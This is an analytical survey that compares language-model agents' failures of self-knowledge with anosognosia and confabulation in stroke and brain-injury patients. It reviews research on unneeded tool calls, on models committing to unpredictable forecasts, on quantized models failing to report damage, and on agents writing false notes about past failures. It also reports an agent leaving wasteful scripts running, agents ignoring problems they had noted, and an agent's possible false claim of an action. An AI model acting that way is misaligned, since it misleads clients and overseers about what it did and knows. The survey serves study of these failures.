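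Li and colleagues describe the combined score as strongly correlated with task success, but the correlation depends on the kind of task. Calculated from their results for the 18 models, the correlation between the score and the pass rate is +0.99 on tasks that needed tools throughout, +0.64 on mixed tasks and −0.67 on tasks that should have needed no tools. The strong correlation on tasks that needed tools throughout is unsurprising, since a model can hardly report live data without calling the tool that supplies it. On the no-tool tasks, models with worse scores tended to complete more of the tasks. Qwen3-Max, for example, completed 96% of them with a combined score of 16, while GPT-5 completed 61% with a score of 72.

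The extra calls may not all have been mistakes. The label "no tool needed" came from rules about what language models in general can do, and nobody checked that each model could do each task unaided, so some of the calls may have helped. The two parts of the test also measure different things, since a person can correctly say that a calculator isn't essential for adding up a bill and still sensibly use one. Some of the 42% in Claude's column may therefore reflect caution, although unnecessary calls take time and cost money.

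### Committing to an unpredictable answer

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) used questions for which the right judgement is much clearer. In August 2026, 12 models played an analyst whose client wanted to know whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days. Over such a short period, this is close to a coin flip. The models could give a probability, search the web for current information, or decline on the grounds that nobody could reliably predict the outcome. The 40 cases dated from after the models' training data ended, and the price rose in half of them.

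Aggarwal varied only the information that came with the question. With no information, the models chose to answer 6.5% of the time. With two past prices, they answered 14.8% of the time, and with a full panel of technical indicators, 54.0%. When the panel belonged to a different asset, the rate fell to 3.5%, so the models were not responding merely to the presence of numbers.

A second experiment, on 24 cases, tested whether it mattered that the numbers were true. Models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full panel of real data. The rate was 38.3% when Aggarwal took the technical indicators from an earlier date, and 36.8% when every number came from another date. The models had no way to detect the substitution, so missing it was not a failure on their part. But the similar rates suggest that the real panel had made them answer more often because of how it looked,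 not because of what it showed about the asset on that date.

The averages hide large differences between models. Three Claude models account for nearly all of the effect in the second experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 4% of the time with the short panel, 63% with the full real one and 71% when the indicators came from another date. Four models never answered and three almost always did, whatever they saw. A model's tendency to answer also changed with the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 46% of the time with the real panel in this experiment but never on a later set of questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather.

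Aggarwal also counts any choice to answer as a commitment, even if the answer is a probability of 50%. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. As the models received more information, they became much more willing to answer, but the average distance of their probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 points to 7.7. Their answers were no use to the client, since their Brier score of 0.281 was worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

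This experiment tests whether models commit to an answer, rather than their ability as such. No model, person or tool could have known the answer, so the limit comes from the question and not from the agent's form, setup or skill. A model that answers has not necessarily overrated itself compared with others, but it has given a client an answer to rely on without a reliable basis for it. The models could read the panels. When a panel did answer the question, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, they never declined and their accuracy was close to 100%.

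The models could also recognise an unpredictable question. Aggarwal added an instruction to classify the question before choosing what to do. With the full panel, the models then labelled it inherently unpredictable 90% of the time. Across the full-panel and bare-question versions, they answered in only four of the 910 cases where they had given that label. The instruction cut the overall rate of answering from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. Without the instruction to classify, the models had apparently not been applying a judgement they could make.

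### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Ash predicted that its background scripts would waste resources but left them running, so it seemed to have knowledge that it did not use. A choice test can help distinguish unused knowledge from missing knowledge by offering an agent the same choice twice, once as normal and once after asking it to judge its own abilities.

Suppose two agents each have 100 software repairs to do and can each complete 50 of them. Either agent can hand any repair to a colleague, who completes half of the repairs passed on, no matter which ones. The numbers below are invented.

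| | Handed over, of the 50 it would fail | Handed over, of the 50 it would complete | Total repairs completed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X, no prompt | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Agent X, told to judge first | 40 | 5 | 67.5 |
| Agent Y, no prompt | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Agent Y, told to judge first | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Without the prompt, agents X and Y look the same. With it, X hands over mainly the repairs it would have failed, so it could already recognize those repairs but had not been using that ability. Y hands over more repairs of every kind, so it has become more cautious but shows no sign of knowing which ones it would fail.

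As in the tests with missing tools, the comparison must include tasks that the agent can do. Without them, X and Y would look identical, with 40 handovers out of 50 each. Aggarwal's questions with known answers serve the same purpose.

Agent Y's result is harder to interpret than X's, because Y might have knowledge that the prompt failed to bring out. In an experiment Aggarwal cites, Sun and colleagues used a model's internal activity to determine whether it needed a tool. This method achieved an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, well above that of the model's own written reasoning. A model can therefore contain useful information that doesn't affect its statements or choices. Y might also simply prefer doing the work itself or passing it on, as some models in the Delegate Game did.

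X may have succeeded without knowing its own strengths, just by recognising that some repairs were long and complicated. A researcher could test this by adding controls like Ackerman's, or by comparing two agents that fail on different repairs, as Kadavath and colleagues did with two models that failed on different questions.

The test also does not show that X would make the right choice in the middle of real work, where nobody prompts it to judge first. Some patients with brain damage similarly admit that they have a deficit but then act as if they had none.

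## Confabulation and unawareness of deficit in patients

A stroke in the right half of the brain can paralyse the left side of the body, a condition called hemiplegia. Some patients insist that nothing is wrong. In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) describe a woman with a paralysed left arm who said "I can move my arm, no problem" and was adamant that she had raised it and clapped her hands.

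The neurologist Joseph Babinski named the condition anosognosia in 1914, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". He concluded that his patients were not pretending, according to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025). He also excluded people with dementia, so a general loss of intellect could not explain his patients' denial.

Patients' actions can contradict what they say about their paralysis. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* that some patients admit they are paralysed but try to walk, while others deny it but stay in bed. Five of the 12 patients in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients* acted as if they knew more about their paralysis than they admitted, and three admitted more after trying to move. A patient can also be aware of a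 paralysed leg but not of a paralysed arm.

### Interviews, ratings and choices

Clinicians usually start with an interview to test whether patients are aware of their paralysis. On a scale that Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986, patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked about their health in general and 1 if they mention it only when asked about their limbs. They score 2 if they admit it only after the examiner demonstrates it, and 3 if they never admit it. In a later interview by Annamaria Berti and colleagues, the examiner asks the patient to touch the examiner's hand with the paralysed one, then asks, "Have you done it?" Some patients deny the paralysis but admit that they did not reach the hand, while others admit neither.

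*The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes the drawbacks of interviews. Patients who hear the same questions repeatedly may learn the expected answers, and patients who have lost their speech can't take part. A test called VATA-M avoids the need for speech by using drawings of eight actions that need both hands and four that need both legs. The patient rates how well they could do each action, a caregiver rates the patient on the same scale, and the difference measures the patient's unawareness. The test also includes impossible actions to identify patients whose ratings make no sense.

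Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, asked 64 stroke patients with hemiplegia to rate their present ability at two-handed tasks, such as tying a knot, from zero (not at all) to ten (as well as usual). Patients who overrated themselves then tried some of the tasks and rated themselves again. The researchers also asked patients how well the examiner would do "if I were in your present state". Some patients who overrated themselves rated the examiner realistically. Both questions depend on the same fact about the patient's arm, so these patients had the relevant information but did not use it when the question was about themselves.

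Researchers can also test awareness by asking patients to choose between tasks. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran offered patients a one-handed task with a small reward or a two-handed task, such as tying a shoelace, with a larger one. Patients with anosognosia tended to choose the two-handed task and did not learn from failing at it. In the errand choice test, patients see pairs of drawings, such as combing one's hair and folding a sheet of paper, and pick the action they would find easier in their current condition. Beccherle and colleagues report that 31% of 73 patients with brain damage misjudged this, although they could judge how complex the actions were in general. Some patients did well on this test and badly on VATA-M, or the reverse, so neither test identifies every patient who is unaware of a deficit.

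### Why estimates of prevalence differ

In Beccherle and colleagues' review, estimates of how many patients with hemiplegia have anosognosia range from 15% to 54%. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) cites another review with a range of 1% to 77%. The estimates differ partly because patients were assessed at different times after their stroke. In a study that followed 58 patients with right-hemisphere damage, about a third had anosognosia after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Some of this apparent recovery may come from patients learning the right answers.

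The measured rate of anosognosia also depends on the threshold for diagnosis. A patient who scores 1 on Bisiach's scale may be fully aware of the paralysis but mention pain first because it is more troubling. One team that required a score of at least 2 found anosognosia in only 10% to 18% of patients.

Clinicians have traditionally linked anosognosia to right-hemisphere damage, partly because of how they test for it. Left-hemisphere damage often impairs speech, which makes interviews unreliable. When researchers used VATA-M's drawings instead, 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage showed signs of anosognosia.

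### The comparator model

Suppose someone decides to lift a cup. The brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict how the movement will look and feel. A mechanism called a comparator checks this prediction against signals from the eyes, skin and muscles. If they match, the person has the ordinary sense of having moved. If they differ enough, the comparator produces an error signal, and the person notices that something went wrong.

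Even healthy people get their sense of having moved mainly from the prediction, and they often correct small errors in a movement without noticing. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou therefore describe anosognosia as an exaggerated form of normal awareness. The patient's arm does not move, but the prediction still gives the patient a sense of having moved it, because the brain does not register the mismatch.

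Researchers disagree about which step fails. Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients never form the intention to move, so they make no prediction that the motionless arm could contradict. Chris Frith and colleagues argued that the intention and prediction are intact but the feedback is missing. Berti and colleagues placed the damage in the comparator. Heilman's account can explain why patients don't discover the paralysis, but it doesn't easily explain why some report movements that never happened.

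Most of the evidence suggests that the intention to move survives. Three blindfolded patients with anosognosia drew lines with the good hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed one. The lines became oval, which suggests that they were still planning the circles. Eight other patients with anosognosia predicted how their paralysed hand would grip a handle with about 80% accuracy, no worse than ten paralysed patients who knew about their paralysis. The researchers worked out the right answers from the good hand's grip, since the two hands are mirror images. Muscle recordings are less consistent. One patient's chest muscles stayed slack when he tried to squeeze with the affected hand, as Heilman would predict, but he may not have been fully paralysed. In a later case, muscles on the paralysed side contracted when the patient tried to reach.

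Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) ran the key experiment, reported in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*. They put a realistic rubber hand where patients would take it for their own left hand, and asked whether the hand had moved. In some trials the patients tried to move the hand themselves, in others they expected the experimenter to move it, and in others they expected no movement. When the rubber hand stayed still, the four patients with anosognosia were more likely to claim it had moved if they had tried to move it. The four paralysed patients without anosognosia did not make this mistake.

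The result counts against the idea that the patients simply had neglect, a common failure to notice the left side of space after a right-hemisphere stroke, because they could see that the hand was still when they had not intended to move it. It also counts against a general inability to notice that something is wrong. But the study compared only four patients with four others. The team reported a p-value below 0.001 from a test that compares ranks, which can't produce a value below about 0.01 with so few people. The calculation presumably counted repeated trials as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

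Brain scans offer some support. Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, found that denial was associated with damage to areas that plan movements, particularly the premotor cortex. They mainly compared 17 patients with anosognosia to 12 without it, all with hemiplegia and neglect. They suggested that the brain monitors movement with the same network that produces it. Gandola and Bottini (2014), in *The physiology of motor delusions in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, found that remaining activity in the motor network preceded patients' false beliefs that they had moved.

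Other scans link anosognosia to damage in different places. A study of 27 patients, from the same year as Berti and colleagues' work, found that the only area with more damage in patients with anosognosia was the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) examined 174 patients and linked the condition to disconnections in three systems, those for movement, emotion and attention. A single broken comparator is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

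### Why the belief survives correction

The comparator model explains a false sense of movement during an attempt to move. It explains less well why a patient who is lying still claims to be able to walk, or why one who has fallen several times still sees no problem. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a 27-year-old man who still had anosognosia more than a year after a head injury. He tried hard to lift his paralysed limbs and said, "oh, dear me, it's not moving", but his awareness did not last. Marcel and colleagues also found patients who noticed their failures and quickly forgot them. The error signal had reached these patients without changing their lasting beliefs about their bodies.

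According to two-factor theories, one factor prompts such a belief and a second keeps the patient from rejecting it. The standard example is the Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced a loved one. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* explains that a familiar face normally produces a stronger bodily response than a stranger's. In people with Capgras delusion this difference is missing, so a wife may look right but feel like a stranger. That experience might suggest the idea of an impostor. Most people would dismiss the idea as absurd, so the theory's second factor is an impaired ability to evaluate beliefs. Supporters of the theory point to patients with frontal damage who also lack the stronger response to familiar faces but don't have the delusion.

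*Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions* (Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart) extends this account to hemiplegia. The first factor is impaired feedback from the paralysed side, which leaves the patient without a normal experience of the paralysis. The second is a cognitive impairment that stops the patient from inferring the paralysis from other evidence, such as what doctors say or being in hospital. A faulty comparator could cause the first factor, so the two theories are compatible. The two-factor account would also explain why some people who lose feeling in a limb still know that it is paralysed, since they have only the first factor.

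The second factor is hard to identify. If it were a general inability to reject false beliefs, patients should have many delusions, but Marcel and colleagues found that they do not generally overestimate their other abilities. A defender of the theory can reply that the impairment leads to a delusion only when a misleading experience has suggested a false belief. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers can measure the second factor separately.

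Some evidence links the start of anosognosia and its persistence to different patterns of brain damage. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* reports that damage to the insula and nearby structures predicted unawareness in the first days after a stroke. When the unawareness lasted longer, patients also had damage elsewhere, including the premotor cortex and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. This pattern would be expected if patients first failed to sense the paralysis and then failed to learn about it.

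In a newer approach, the brain revises its beliefs by combining them with new signals, giving more weight to whichever seems more precise. After decades with a working arm, a person believes very firmly that it works. If brain damage makes signals from the arm seem imprecise, the person keeps believing this. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* modeled this idea mathematically and tested it on 26 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, who had to revise their beliefs about their movements both before and after acting.

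### Motives, emotions and indifference

In the 1950s, Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that anosognosia is a psychological defence against a catastrophe. They asked relatives what the patients had been like before their illness. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, patients who denied their paralysis had used denial to cope with earlier problems more often than patients who admitted it. The relatives already knew how the patients were behaving when they gave these accounts, which may have affected what they remembered.

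A wish not to be paralysed can't alone explain several facts about anosognosia. People have as much reason to deny a paralysed right arm as a paralysed left one, but doctors see anosognosia more often after damage to the right hemisphere, even if the difference is smaller than they once thought. Many patients deny the paralysis while admitting other serious problems. Putting cold water in the ear, which stimulates the balance system, can also make anosognosia disappear briefly, and it is hard to see why this would remove the wish.

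Emotion does have some influence, though. Besharati and colleagues gave eight patients with anosognosia and eight without it a sentence-completion test unrelated to movement, praising them after each trial of an easy part and criticising them after each trial of a hard part. Before and after each part, they scored the patients' unawareness of their paralysis from 0 to 7. After the criticism, the score fell by about 2.6 points in the patients with anosognosia and 0.8 in the others. Praise did not improve awareness. The woman who had claimed to have clapped her hands now said that her arm felt weak, tried to tie a knot and admitted that she couldn't.

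The praise always came first, so the team reversed the order for two more patients, who also improved after criticism. The effect was gone when the researchers retested the main group one to three days later. This result does little to confirm the defence theory, because patients who use denial to protect themselves might be expected to deny more after criticism. Besharati and colleagues suggest that damage to the insula and other deep structures weakens the emotional signals that would normally lead a person to revise beliefs about their body. Bad news about anything may briefly compensate for this.

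Other patients admit that they are paralysed but show little concern about it, a condition Babinski called anosodiaphoria. Unlike in anosognosia, the patient's belief is correct, but it lacks its usual emotional force. Patients with either condition can still feel distress and may be upset by minor disappointments. Anosodiaphoria can occur with or without outright denial, and a clinician who asks only whether the arm is weak will miss it.

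### Watching oneself on video

In 2009, Fotopoulou, Rudd and colleagues reported the first lasting recovery from anosognosia after a treatment. Their patient, LM, was a 76-year-old woman who claimed she could walk and clap and falsely remembered washing and dressing herself on the ward without help. The team filmed her answering questions about her paralysis and failing to reach for the examiner's hand with her left hand. When they showed her the 90-second clip, she immediately said she had not been very realistic, according to a review by Besharati and colleagues. She was still aware of her paralysis a month later, but her depression score had risen.

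The video changed two things at once. LM saw herself from the outside, as she would see another person, and she was not trying to move as she watched. The first change fits Marcel and colleagues' finding that some patients judge the examiner's ability better than their own. The second fits the comparator model, because a patient who isn't trying to move has no prediction to override what she sees. LM said she had kept hoping she could move, which suggests that motivation played a part too.

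One patient can't show whether this works, especially since many people recover from anosognosia without treatment. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer’s Disease* describes two more patients who became aware of their paralysis after watching themselves, one 15 days after a stroke and the other 89 days after. Spontaneous recovery is a less likely explanation for the later case, but there was no untreated group for comparison. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* finds that video feedback and training in which patients compare what they meant to do with what happened are more promising than many alternatives, but there is no strong evidence for any treatment.

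In a study of 40 people with schizophrenia, 21 watched a recording of themselves during a psychotic episode and 19 watched an actor portraying the same symptoms. Insight improved in both groups, with no clear difference between them. For these patients at least, seeing the symptoms from the outside may have mattered more than seeing themselves.

### False memories and how they arise

LM's memory of washing and dressing herself was a confabulation. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines a confabulation as a false memory that a person produces without intending to deceive. Patients who confabulate feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. Confabulation can accompany anosognosia, but each also occurs alone. For example, a patient may confabulate about yesterday's lunch but know that her arm is paralysed.

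Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulations, which are answers to questions, from spontaneous ones, which are unprompted. Healthy people may also confabulate when pressed for details they have forgotten. The spontaneous form is more serious, and patients may act on the false memory. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a woman in hospital who insisted that she had to go home to feed her baby, although her child was over 30.

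*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* points out that confabulating patients, like healthy people, tend to say "I don't know" to questions such as what they did on March 13, 1985. This is evidence against an old theory that patients fill gaps in their memory to avoid embarrassment, because they should then invent an answer whenever they can't remember one. Another theory, that confabulations make a patient's situation seem better than it is, can't account for all of them, because many are pleasant but some are dark.

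Schnider proposes that the brain normally checks whether a thought refers to the present before the person becomes aware of it. He calls this check reality filtering and places it in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. The woman's memory of having a baby to feed was real, but it was decades old. When the filter fails, an old memory like this feels relevant now, and the patient acts on it.

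Schnider tested the idea by first measuring ordinary memory: he showed patients a series of pictures, some of them more than once, and asked them to point out the repeats. Later he showed the same pictures in a new order and asked only for repeats within the new series. All the pictures were now familiar, so patients had to tell whether they had seen a picture in this series or only in the earlier one. Patients who acted on their confabulations mistook many more pictures for repeats in the second series than in the first. Patients with equally poor memories who did not confabulate in this way showed no such increase. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* adds that the severity of memory loss is only weakly related to disorientation, which also suggests that the filter is separate from memory. According to the review, however, reality filtering is not yet an established brain function.

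Strategic-retrieval accounts, which Morris Moscovitch and others developed, explain confabulation as a failure in how people search their memory and check the results. Some cues bring back a memory automatically, as a friend's face brings back a name. A question such as "What did you do last weekend?" requires a search. The person has to choose where to look, judge whether a result feels right, and compare it with other things they know. A patient who can't do this may accept the first plausible result. Moscovitch and Brenda Melo found that confabulating patients also gave false accounts of historical events, which they could not have confused with the present as the woman did with her baby.

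The strategic retrieval and reality filtering theories may describe different patients. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* links strategic retrieval particularly to provoked confabulations, since a question forces patients to search their memory. Reality filtering better explains why a patient would leave, unprompted, to feed a baby.

### Explanations without access to the cause

People can also give false explanations of their own behaviour when their memory is intact. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied P.S., a young man. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. When he then chose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. They asked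 him why, and he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The shovel went with the snow, but the half of the brain that produced P.S.'s answer had no information about the snow. He did not say that he was guessing or that he didn't know. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that explains whatever the person does or feels, and that it works in healthy people too. The evidence comes from a small number of unusual patients. P.S.'s answer was a sensible inference from what he could report, but he treated it as knowledge.

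Langer and Bogousslavsky discuss a similar account of anosognosia, in which damage cuts the left hemisphere off from information about the left arm, and the left hemisphere then produces a rationalisation. But patients typically continue to deny the paralysis even when the arm is shown on their right side, where the left hemisphere can see it, which suggests that the missing information is not the whole problem.

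In *Brain Fiction* (2005), the philosopher William Hirstein tried to cover all of these cases with one theory. According to Hirstein, a person confabulates if they make a claim, believe it and are confident of it, but the belief is badly grounded and they don't know this although they should. They need not intend to fill a gap, and the claim need not be about a memory. It could even be true by luck.

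Hirstein's explanation has two stages. First, damage to a system for perception, memory or awareness of the body produces a false belief. Then a failure of checking, usually in the frontal lobes, leaves it uncorrected. This closely resembles the two-factor theory of delusions and has the same weakness, since "a failure of checking" could mean a different fault in each disorder. P.S. fits the definition better than the explanation, because his operation cut a connection in the brain without damaging the frontal lobes.

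### When awareness should fail and what should restore it

The theories make different predictions about when patients will be wrong and what will help them.

| Theory | Awareness should fail when | Awareness should return when |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The patient tries to move and the mismatch goes unregistered | The comparator recovers, or the patient sees the arm without trying to move it |
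| Two-factor | A misleading experience occurs together with poor evaluation of beliefs | Either problem improves enough for the patient to reject the belief |
| Motivational | The truth is too painful to accept | The patient can face the loss |
| Reality filtering | An old memory or plan feels relevant to the present | The filter recovers |
| Strategic retrieval | A question requires a difficult search of memory | Better cues or checks make the search easier |
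| Interpreter | The system that explains an action lacks information about its cause | That system receives the information |
| Hirstein's theory | A damaged system produces a false belief and checking fails | The information or the checking improves |

Video self-observation is consistent with several of these predictions, because it supplies new evidence, changes the point of view and removes the attempt to move. Live video could distinguish between some of them by showing a patient from the outside while she tries to raise her paralysed arm. If her intention to move overrides the evidence, she should still claim that the arm went up, but if the outside view helps, she should see that it did not. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou note that nobody could run this test with LM, because the first video had already restored her awareness.

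## Whether the clinical models explain the behaviour of language models

A paralysed patient who says that her arm works and an agent that promises to carry a parcel make similar claims, but the causes may differ. A clinical theory can explain the agent's claim only if the agent has a counterpart to whatever has failed in the patient and its errors come and go under the conditions the theory predicts. Researchers can test this more directly in models than in patients, because they can damage a model on purpose, read its internal activity and compare it with an undamaged copy.

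### Damage that models do not report

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata ran the closest test so far in *Anosognosia in LLMs* (October 2026). They damaged models by quantization, which stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, at lower precision. Rounding weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 saves memory but may make the model worse. The team used four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights and several rounding methods. They asked each version whether it had been modified, whether it was quantized, and whether its weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 wordings, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

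The 8-bit models answered much as the originals did. Some 4-bit models, such as Qwen3-8B, reported quantization more often, but others did not. Because the answers varied so much between rounding methods, Izawa and colleagues attribute the change to general deterioration, not awareness. Some patients regain awareness after watching themselves on video, so the team showed each model an answer it had given to an ordinary question and asked again. This made no consistent difference.

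To test whether the models contained any information to report, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. After the first quantized layer, a probe could tell the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions apart with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes that used only the text written by the three versions reached just under 40%.

The damage therefore left a clear trace inside the models, but the trace did not show in their answers. This resembles the stroke patients who overrated themselves but judged the examiner realistically, although those patients could use the information when the question was about someone else. A probe shows only that an outside observer can find the information, just as a brain scan can reveal a stroke without showing that the patient knows about it.

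The team next tried to teach the models to report the trace. It trained one small add-on to work with all three versions of a model and used identical prompts, so the right answer could come only from the internal activity. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, even with new wordings of the question. But the add-on failed on rounding methods that were not in its training, and labelled every 8-bit model made with them as 16-bit. Even changing a setting within the familiar method sharply reduced accuracy. The add-on had learned to label a few particular traces, whereas a patient who regains awareness of a paralysed arm knows that it won't move, whatever caused the stroke.

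The questions also differed from those that doctors ask. A doctor asks whether the patient can lift an arm, while asking a model about bits is more like asking the patient which artery is blocked. Most of the 8-bit models had hardly any deficit to notice, so one that said it was working normally would have been right about its abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 8-bit rounding changed scores by at most 0.4 points, except in one model with one method.

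The 4-bit damage was sometimes severe, with simple rounding cutting Qwen3-32B's score from 69.1 to 25.8. A better test of anosognosia would ask this damaged version to forecast its score. If it forecast about the same score as the undamaged version did, it would have lost much of its ability without lowering its estimate of that ability.

Izawa and colleagues contrast their result with video replay, concluding that the promising route to awareness in models is through internal states, whereas patients can benefit from seeing themselves. The comparison is not quite fair, because LM, the patient who recovered after watching a video, saw an arm fail to move, which any viewer would have seen, while the models reread text in which even a trained probe detected almost no sign of damage. When the team trained models to compare texts from all three versions side by side, the models identified the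 4-bit text more than 85% of the time, but they could hardly tell which version had produced a text shown on its own.

An agent's failures are often easier to see, for example in an error message or an empty outbox. Khullar and colleagues' experiment is closer to video replay, because the models could see broken code. Like the patient LM, they did better when they looked at their own work from the outside, separating working patches from broken ones better in a new conversation than just after writing them.

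### Whether models can observe their own states

A more basic difference, which Izawa and colleagues note, is that anosognosia comes from damage to monitoring circuits that once worked, while language models probably never developed such circuits. Experiments on introspection test how much models can monitor themselves.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o, the second model, predicted it, which suggests that self-prediction does not depend only on those facts. Before this training, models predicted themselves about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they could not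 predict features of long outputs such as stories. A software repair is also a long output, so this kind of introspection would help little in forecasting one.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model might predict its own behaviour better than another model does merely because the two differ in their training or built-in tendencies. They tested models without extra training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, the models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, were no closer to their own internal probabilities than to those of other models.

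In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. Lindsey then added that pattern while a model was doing something else and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

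Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on the comparator model, in which the brain checks a movement against a prediction made from the intention to move. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply, and Claude normally said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's internal activity from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on internal activity from before the word appeared. The planted intention made Claude claim a word it had not chosen, much as patients in the rubber-hand experiment who had tried to move said they had moved, even though they could see that they had not.

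This is the best evidence that a language model has something like a comparator, but it concerns words rather than actions. Researchers could adapt the rubber-hand experiment to agents by letting an agent plan to send an email, blocking the action and showing the agent a log with no email in it. If the comparator model applies, this agent should claim to have sent the email more often than an agent that sees the same log but never planned to send it.

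Two other studies suggest that what models detect is quite general. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its internal activity directly. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying its source.

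Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that a concept had been injected without reliably identifying it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. Similarly, the split-brain patient P.S. gave a plausible reason for pointing to a shovel, although the speaking half of his brain had no access to the real one.

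Models do report some kinds of damage. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) switched off a random part of a model's internal activity or added random noise to it. When they did neither, each model falsely reported a disturbance at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most models reported the missing activity at least 66% of the time and the noise at least 95.9% of the time. Three models did worse, including Llama 3.1 8B, which Izawa and colleagues also tested.

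The disagreement with the quantization study may come from the size of the disturbance, or from the quantized model having no normal state to compare itself with, because the rounding affects everything it does. A stroke patient has such a reference after decades with a working arm. Izawa and colleagues suggest giving a model one by having it memorise its undamaged state.

### False notes about past failures

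Agents that keep notes can also develop something like a false memory. In *Honest Lying*, a paper from the ICML machine learning conference, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied the Reflexion agent design. After failing a task, a Reflexion agent writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again.

The researchers analysed old logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo doing simulated household tasks. In 16 of the 50 tasks that took more than one attempt, at least half of the agent's later notes nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 notes on those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the system told the agent before every attempt to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of the agent's notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

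Dixit and colleagues call this "memory confabulation" and connect it to failures of reality monitoring, in which people mistake something they imagined for something they observed. In one of their cases, an agent followed a search route that belonged to a different room for three attempts. This also fits Schnider's theory of reality filtering, in which an old memory feels relevant to the present. But an agent's memory is text that it reads along with the task, so it may simply have followed the wrong one of two conflicting texts, which does not require a faulty sense of what is current.

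The problem may also be specific to an old model. Dixit and colleagues ran the same experiment with GPT-4o mini, which named the right object in all 142 of its notes. It still solved only two of the 16 tasks, so remembering the task was usually not enough to complete it.

To test whether the notes did harm, the team erased them before each attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo then solved two tasks on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts when it had its notes. It failed the other 14 within the limit of ten attempts. The paper gives conflicting figures for the original runs. It reports that these 16 tasks took 7.6 attempts on average to solve, but also that the original agent solved none of them within ten. The notes may therefore have helped with some of the 14 tasks it failed without them.

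Dixit and colleagues blame pass-or-fail feedback, which leaves the agent to guess why it failed. They replaced the agent's own diagnosis with a program's list of the actions that had not worked. The share of notes naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the agent solved three tasks. But the new prompt also repeated the task and included an instruction to name the exact objects, and these changes alone could have produced much of the improvement.

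Either way, better information corrected most of the notes. Confabulating patients often reject the correct information when someone gives it to them.

### Knowing about a problem and ignoring it

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) compares agents that mention a problem but carry on anyway to patients with anosodiaphoria, who admit that they are paralysed but show little concern. Anosognosia does not fit these agents, because they have recognised the problem.

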